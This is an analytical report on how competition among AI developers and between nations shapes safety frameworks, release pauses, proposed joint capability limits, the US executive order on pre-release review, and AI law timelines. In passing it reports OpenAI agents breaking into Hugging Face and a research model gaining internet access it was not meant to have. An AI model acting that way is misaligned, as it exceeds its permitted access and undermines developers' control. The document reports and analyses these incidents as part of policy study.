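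Developers still need to test the versions they release to customers, because many harms begin at release. METR accepts that tests before release can prevent outsiders from using a model to commit cybercrime or learn how to build weapons of mass destruction. But *Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative essay from 2026, argues that if a developer holds a model back and keeps developing at the same speed, its internal models get further ahead of those the public can use. The essay therefore advises against delaying a release unless AI development slows down as well. That advice is riskiest for open-weight models, which developers can't recall.

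## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

AI companies' safety frameworks are more direct evidence of competitive pressure than their release dates, which rarely show why a company released a model when it did. In these frameworks, a developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written in theirs that some of their precautions may depend on what rivals do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

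A company's safety framework is imperfect evidence of its motives. A company that can't meet its own standard may prefer to blame its competitors, and outsiders can't check whether it would have kept its promise without competition.

### OpenAI's clause about other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, which trigger extra safeguards. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

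OpenAI attached conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The promise to stay more protective sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If a competitor released a model with almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is stricter as written, but it relies on OpenAI's estimate of a risk that nobody can measure well.

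Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision objected to the clause, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" even if no rival misbehaves, because OpenAI hardly specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

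OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written partly for the EU AI Act, says the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework. But Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the April 2025 wording may not last.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic used to make a stronger safety promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its rivals were doing.

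The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The version in force in December, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic won't commit to following them alone. For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even hackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security.

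Anthropic says it loosened the promise because the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account it acted before any rival had forced it to. An Anthropic executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

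Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Situation when such a model exists or is close | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
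| Strong evidence that every competitor with one, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor is close, and its precautions are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row, a close race against a careless rival, is where the formal models tend to predict the most danger, and it may also be the row that applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a similar model.

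In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. But many pauses that its old policy would have required are now optional.

Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company recommended some precautions for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. This is broader than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. According to Semafor, DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulation.

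### Who sets the standard?

Suppose two developers block 90% of attempts to get a model's help with a weapon, and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 10%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two might decide they can block only 20%. The third company, which could be the smallest, would then have lowered the standard at all three.

The companies can reply that their safeguards were no longer protecting many people, because an attacker could use the third model. Keeping the safeguards at 90% would mostly frustrate legitimate customers, some of whom would leave for the least careful company.

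This defence has some force for misuse, since an attacker needs only one weak model, but it holds only while that model is available. An open-weight model stays available for good, but the developer of a closed one can tighten its filters the following week, and rivals that had loosened theirs would then have to restore them. The defence is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because each developer adds its own risk of an incident, however careless its rivals are. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage didn't depend on how carefully other companies tested their models.

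For those dangers, the case for flexibility has to be that the careful company will do more good if it stays ahead of its rivals, but every developer can believe this about itself.

Anthropic argues that competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, but the mechanism is plausible, and players in the race experiment also copied a rival's caution.

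Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence while also pushing them to be more careful. He thinks Anthropic's own standard is inadequate, which would make this a bad bargain. He also points out that a company can raise standards from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks it works less well.

How far standards could slide depends on the details of each policy. Anthropic has set some minimums that apply regardless of what rivals do, such as a promise to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must publish a report that compares its precautions with its rivals' and describes what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit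 Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also admit when the total risk is high, even if its own contribution is small.

These rules make it harder for a company to weaken its safety promises unnoticed. But public notice restrains a company only if customers, employees or lawmakers react, and Anthropic can redact the public report. Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only when the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant. Fixed minimums are a firmer restraint, although they were set for today's dangers and could be too low for later models.

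### Developers that held back anyway

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back without waiting for their rivals. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

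The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, but Fable 5 took the top score, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost its lead by waiting. That is less surprising if Anthropic was already months ahead. The Mythos case shows that a leader can delay a release and stay ahead, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a company that is level with its rivals. Anthropic also kept selling other models during the restriction, including Opus 4.8 from 28 May.

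OpenAI's pauses affected development itself. On 18 August, about a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. As OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

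Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The release dates don't show this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 16 days after it announced the August pause, and it launched another model on 22 September, in the middle of the September pause. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 that same day and Sonnet 5.5 six days later, but it must have trained both before it could know how long OpenAI would stop. If rivals gained anything from those eleven days, the gain would appear in models released months later, and nobody could separate it from other influences on those models.

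Anthropic's latest delay will last at least six weeks, longer than the 33 days the company had averaged between flagship releases that year. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

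Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend, which Nolan mentions, of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

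These cases contradict the claim that a frontier developer can't slow down unless its rivals do, but they fit the weaker claim that competition limits how long a company will wait. The September pause lasted less than two weeks. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, though it would be an ordinary delay in a drug trial or an aircraft certification.

### A limit for every developer

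By the autumn of 2026, leading developers were asking for someone to restrain them all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they couldn't safely slow the race alone. Amodei called for a slower pace that September, and on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

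A joint limit changes the incentive because companies that stop together mostly keep their competitive positions, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. They could still compete on price and reliability, which matters to Altman and Brockman, who credit competition with driving progress and giving people choice.

The limit would most restrict the leading developer, though, who would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. The company whose signature mattered most would therefore have the most to lose by signing. Below the limit, developers would have as much reason to hurry as before.

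Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. If it typically gives the actual next fragment a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, and if it gives 25%, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training, and tracks the logarithm, known as the loss.

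The Rupture Brief puts the prediction loss of OpenAI's models at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability they gave to the correct next fragment of text rose only from 37% to 47%. Because such a small change accompanied a large gain in ability, a limit on perplexity would need very precise measurement.

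Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one can't be compared with 0.8 at another. He also argued that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit based on perplexity would have treated them the same. But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI improved o1 after pre-training.

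Kaplan's second objection is more serious. A shared test could fix the first, but no pre-training score can measure what a developer adds later. Perplexity might still work as one limit among several, since pre-training is expensive and hard to hide.

### Checking the limit, and competition law

A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, so someone other than the developers would have to write it, keep it secret and replace it regularly. Scores would also have to be calculated per character, because different models divide text into fragments of different lengths. Even then, a company could submit a weaker model and keep a stronger one to itself.

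Neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check compliance, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators who work inside the companies, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and wants the law to require them. People with an employee's access could see training runs that never lead to a release, so they would notice a breach sooner.

A limit on timing would be easier to check than a limit on capability, because inspectors would need dates and usage records instead of a common scale of intelligence. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. Inspectors would still have to decide which models count as significantly more powerful, and a company could try to stay just below the threshold.

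Competition law is a further obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel. Article 101, the EU's main treaty provision on cartels, expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, one among AI developers would be meant to improve safety, and Article 101 allows exemptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But the developers would have to show that a less restrictive agreement couldn't achieve those benefits.

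American courts may be less receptive to a safety argument. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept harm from competition as a defence. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they said that racing makes them careless and that they should therefore agree to race less. They might reduce their legal risk by agreeing only on tests and safety standards, or by asking the authorities for an opinion in advance.

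Each company can also announce conditional promises on its own, as Anthropic has done, and hope that others respond. If every leading developer promised to be careful as long as the others were, none would have to go first, though each would still need proof that the others were keeping their promises. A law that set the limit would avoid most of the cartel problem, since the companies would be obeying a government rather than an agreement among themselves.

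## How rivalry between nations shapes the rules

A government can set limits for its own AI developers but not for those in a rival country. Officials who believe that a month's delay at home helps that country catch up have a reason to accept a shorter review or a voluntary rule, even if they think stricter oversight would reduce the danger.

Many American politicians hold this belief, and AI companies have encouraged it. Law professor Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" OpenAI told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us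 by 2030".

Such statements don't prove that rivalry has changed any rule, because a politician who dislikes regulation for other reasons can still cite China. Executive Order 14409 is better evidence because the draft that Trump declined to sign in May 2026 leaked, so anyone can compare it with the order he signed 12 days later.

### From 90 days to 30

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street executives about it, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House then responded to Mythos by drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, government agencies would use classified tests to decide which models had enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such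 a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to anyone, including partners, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The proposal was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft already included a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, tech companies still pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

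Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't like what he saw in the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

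That morning Trump had taken a call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March and still had influence with him. Sacks feared that voluntary review would work like licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a future government could make it mandatory, according to press accounts summarised in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). He also warned that the order would hurt the US in its race with China. White House officials had thought he supported the order.

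AI companies were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system, according to Kahn. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also helped to talk Trump out of signing. Semafor's sources gave a similar account. Musk called the report false and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg, too, had talked to Trump only afterwards.

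Trump also faced pressure for stricter rules from his own side. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies urged him to make testing mandatory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

It's hard to tell how much China mattered to the decision. One source told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Others in the industry asked why the Treasury would help lead the search for software flaws, and whether 90 days of government access would prevent companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump's own argument was also odd. He said the US had "a very substantial lead" (Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect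 America From Cyber Threats*, 2026), but a substantial lead would make a short delay less risky.

Trump signed the order on 2 June after senior aides persuaded him that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a news report that the University of Georgia reposted. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the text "nearly identical" to the draft, except that the 90-day window had become 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the review voluntary when others in the discussions wanted it mandatory.

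Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". Many press accounts differ slightly, describing 30 days of access before public release. If the partners have the model for a month before the public does, the government will have had it for up to 60 days by the public launch. The order also keeps the draft's clause that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

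Fear of falling behind China may therefore have delayed the order by 12 days and cut the maximum review by two thirds, but it didn't stop the order. In *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, an article on the Chinese military's news site, Wang (2026) calls 30 days a compromise between 90 and 14. The midpoint would have been 52 days, so 30 is much closer to the 14 the companies wanted.

### A review that fits the release schedule

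White House advisor Sacks called the 30-day review period a "game changer" because it let developers take part "without delaying new model releases" (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026). Thirty days matches the pace of releases, since Anthropic and OpenAI were each launching a flagship model about once a month in early 2026.

This reasoning bases the time limit for a review on how often companies release models, rather than on how long it takes to find out what a model can do. If developers began to release flagship models every two weeks, the same argument would support a two-week review. The limit could become too short for the work even if officials were no slower than before and models had become more dangerous.

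For now, 30 days may be enough for testing. That is about 21 business days, slightly more than the European standard of 20 and more than most outside evaluators have reported getting. Repairs can take longer. Anthropic's partners had about two months with Mythos Preview before the public got a similar model, and the company was still adding 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order. However, the government's 30 days come before such partner access and don't replace it, so the total time defenders have depends on how long the developer then keeps the model restricted.

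Sacks's claim that 30 days causes no delay is true only if the developer would have spent those days on its own tests or preparations anyway. The law firm Skadden was less sure, and its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers work out whether their release schedules should allow for the extra 30 days.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a government that took the full 90 days to review each model would have about six under review at any time, compared with two if it took 30. A shorter window could therefore help an agency with few staff, provided that most of the 90 days would have been spent waiting.

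Sacks also said that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and to leave out small updates such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). That would shorten the queue further. But the order contains no such rule, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

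### Three premises behind the China argument

Abiri thinks the argument for holding back regulation because of China fails even when judged by its effect on national security. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as the belief that each extra month of speed improves national security more than any near-term risk reduction from oversight could. He argues that this is true only if a lead won by moving fast lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and being first adds more security than rushing removes.

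Abiri cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index to show how quickly a lead can shrink. In January 2024, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. By February 2025, the lead was 1.7%. The gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the US had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that methods spread quickly through published models, researchers who change jobs and falling costs.

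These scores probably exaggerate how far China has caught up. A gap on a test like MMLU shrinks as both countries' models approach full marks, even if one remains much better at harder tasks. Abiri's broader point, that American leads last for months rather than decades, is sound. But people who worry about China can accept it too, since a three-month delay matters more when the lead is short.

Abiri's evidence that regulation doesn't have to slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40%. In the US, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and other reforms. Both examples show that a well-designed approval process is faster than a badly designed one, but not that it is faster than having no approval process,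 which is the relevant comparison for American AI companies. Even the improved drug review takes about ten times as long as the 30 days in Trump's order.

Some regulation is also expensive. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

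On security, Abiri argues that adversaries get the same abilities a few months later, while the country that hurried has fewer protections against cyberattacks, biological weapons and, eventually, AI that nobody controls. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to build AI more capable than people could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They don't think China is committed to such a race yet. If they are right, the US could provoke the competition it fears.

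Much of this debate concerns AI that doesn't exist yet, so neither side can settle it with evidence. The Mythos case supports a more limited view. A lead of several months was useful because Anthropic held the model back from general release and shared it with defenders before attackers had anything like it. A government review before release is one way to organise such a delay.

Abiri also makes his task easier by attacking an extreme position that few officials would take, that a month of speed is worth more than any possible reduction in risk. Most officials could accept a light review and reject a burdensome one, and the signed order is a compromise of that kind.

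### The case for worrying about delay

There is a good argument for caution about regulation that is less extreme than Abiri's. Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted Trump to sign the draft, but they call 90 days "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. They also accept that someone could sincerely think the extra security is small compared with the harm of slowing American AI, which they describe as compounding.

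The American lead may also be too small to allow a slowdown. Semafor calls it "tenuous" and describes China as playing catch-up while it tries to end its dependence on Western chips. China may also not slow down if America does. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Sacks wrote that former President Biden's AI order had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American AI development would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

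Whether China reciprocates matters most for dangers that both countries share. If a careless Chinese developer could lose control of a powerful model, American caution removes only part of the risk. But the order was mainly meant to protect American computer systems from hackers, starting with the government's own. The US would benefit from fixing flaws in those systems early even if China reviewed nothing.

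Using China as a reason to keep the review voluntary is also a problem because a leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American company. A mandatory review would delay all American developers equally without changing their order, whereas a voluntary one puts those that take part at a disadvantage. By weakening the rule to help the US compete with China, the government gave American companies a reason to avoid the review, which is the kind of pressure that the models of racing companies describe.

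Rivalry doesn't always make governments more lenient. A government that sees AI as a strategic asset may urge its companies to move faster, then soon afterwards stop them from sharing a model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and later in June it pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to about 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web (2026) quotes an AI executive who called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". These steps went further than anything in the draft that Trump had rejected as too restrictive.

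### How long is the American lead?

Epoch AI has estimated the gap between American and Chinese models with the combined score it uses to rank models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average. The delay ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's second estimate compares closed models with open-weight ones, regardless of country. It found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. This suggests the Chinese gap may have narrowed, because the highest-scoring open-weight models in that period were Chinese. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to score higher, had come out five months earlier. The margins of error are wide, though, and a few months of data can't establish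 a trend.

The table shows how much of a lead would remain if the US government used the whole review period for every model, each day of review delayed the release by a day, and Chinese developers carried on as before.

| Review period | Lead left if it starts at 7 months | Lead left if it starts at 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 30 days | 6 months | 3 months |
| 90 days | 4 months | 1 month |

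Even with a 90-day review, the US stays ahead on average, but with a starting lead of four months, the review nearly erases its advantage. Given the margins of error, an official could reasonably worry that a 90-day review would let China take the lead. The figures offer much less support for that worry about a 30-day review.

The loss also happens only once. If every American model came out 90 days late, the best public model would always be three months older than it could have been, but the gap wouldn't grow with each release. It would grow, as some critics fear, only if the delay also slowed work on the next model, which could happen through lost revenue or a lack of feedback from users. But the order does not require a developer to stop training, or to stop its own staff from using a model, while the government examines it.

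For the same reason, the table may exaggerate the risk to national security. Epoch AI compares models after their release, but a country's military strength could depend more on models that the public can't use. The order would give the government access to a covered model before its launch. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between the best unreleased models in each country, which could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

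### China has rules too

China has had binding rules for generative AI since the summer of 2023, although some supporters of lighter regulation assume that Chinese companies can release whatever they like. Before offering a service to the public, a company must register its algorithm, pass a security assessment and make sure the service reflects "core socialist values". According to an analysis that Abiri cites, the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed their assessment. That is twice as long as the American draft would have allowed.

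Approval later became faster. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025, or about 18 a month. Abiri says most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

China's rules are an imperfect comparison because much of the review concerns political content. A model could avoid every forbidden topic and still be very good at breaking into computers. China's experience does show that a country can make its companies wait for approval and still stay within months of the frontier, but not how close China would be without the rules.

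The Chinese government has also weakened its rules, possibly for the same reason as Trump. Its 2023 draft would have required a licence for every generative AI service, but the final version dropped this, and Reuters described the result as "far less onerous". Some scholars think competition with the US influenced the change. Abiri warns that Beijing's internal discussions are secret, so outsiders have to infer its motives from public statements and changes between drafts. In the American case, they at least have the president's own explanation and accounts from people involved.

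Other governments face different pressures, so one American order is weak evidence about them. Britain postponed a broad AI bill partly because, in Abiri's account, policymakers worried about scaring off investment, a concern even for a country that isn't trying to lead the world in AI. The EU adopted binding safety duties for the most powerful models in 2024, when the contest between the US and China was already intense. This may have been easier because the EU has few frontier developers of its own to hold back, but a single decision in Washington isn't enough to test that explanation.

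China's newest proposal would also restrict what its developers can export. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. Until the list is final, they must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

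An American official who counts each month of delay at home as a gain for China should also count the delays China imposes on its own companies. China's draft export rules might not add much to those delays, however, because they don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and they exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. The rules would also simplify licensing for new open-source exports, so Chinese developers could probably still release open-weight models to the rest of the world with little delay.

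## How long AI laws take to make and apply

China turned a draft into binding rules for generative AI in four months. The EU took more than five years to get from its first AI proposal to the power to fine a frontier developer. For the three American states with frontier AI laws, the equivalent time is 11 to 22 months. Most of this variation comes from how each government makes its rules, and little from the pace of AI releases.

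### Which dates to count

A law can enter into force before companies have to obey it, and regulators may not be able to punish violations until later still. The EU AI Act, for example, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for new general-purpose models applied a year later. The Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes other powers that began that day, such as demanding documents, getting access to models for evaluation and ordering a developer to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

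The date a bill was introduced can also mislead. Illinois's records date SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, to 24 January 2025. But the original text, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025), made technical changes to a law on predatory loans. The state Senate replaced all of it with an AI law in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A fairer starting point is 3 February 2026, the date BillTrack50's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives for SB 3312, a bill with the same title as the final law.

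The EU's starting date has the same flaw. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no duties specific to general-purpose models. The European Parliament added detailed ones to its version in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. Those rules took just over three years from then to become enforceable.

The table uses the formal proposal for the EU and SB 3312 for Illinois. California's dates come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law with its history. The introduction date for New York's RAISE Act comes from the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and its other dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

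| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | First enforcement powers | Proposal to powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 (frameworks and audits: 1 January 2028) | 1 January 2027 | 11 months |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
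| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (AI in regulated products: 2 August 2028) | Same dates | 79 or 87 months |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | – | – | – |

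China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published its draft rules for generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared and took comments for a month. It could move so fast because it did not need a parliamentary vote. The rules rely on penalties in cybersecurity and data laws that China had passed in 2016 and 2021, and developers could use an existing register of algorithms. Counting from the April 2023 draft therefore leaves out much of the legislative work.

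Illinois was quick because it had other states' laws to copy. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that lawmakers modelled SB 315 on the laws of California and New York. The EU had no such template, and its AI Act covers far more, from toys and medical devices to hiring software, while the three state laws apply to a handful of companies.

### Eight models for one law

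Anthropic released eight Opus models between the European Commission's proposal and the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models: Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and the seven from Opus 4 to Opus 5. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January, but eight Opus models have already come out since March 2025, in about a third of the time covered by the EU count. The equivalent count is three for California and five so far for Illinois. Including Anthropic's other lines, such as Sonnet and Fable, would raise every count.

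The count of eight models for one law depends as much on Anthropic's release schedule as on the legislature's pace. The count is the same for the EU and New York, although the EU took almost three times as long, because Anthropic released nearly all its Opus models after May 2025.

The count also makes a legislature look worse the earlier it starts. If the Commission had waited until June 2025 to propose the same rules, and the EU had rushed them through by August 2026, the count would have fallen from eight to six, but the rules would not have protected anyone sooner.

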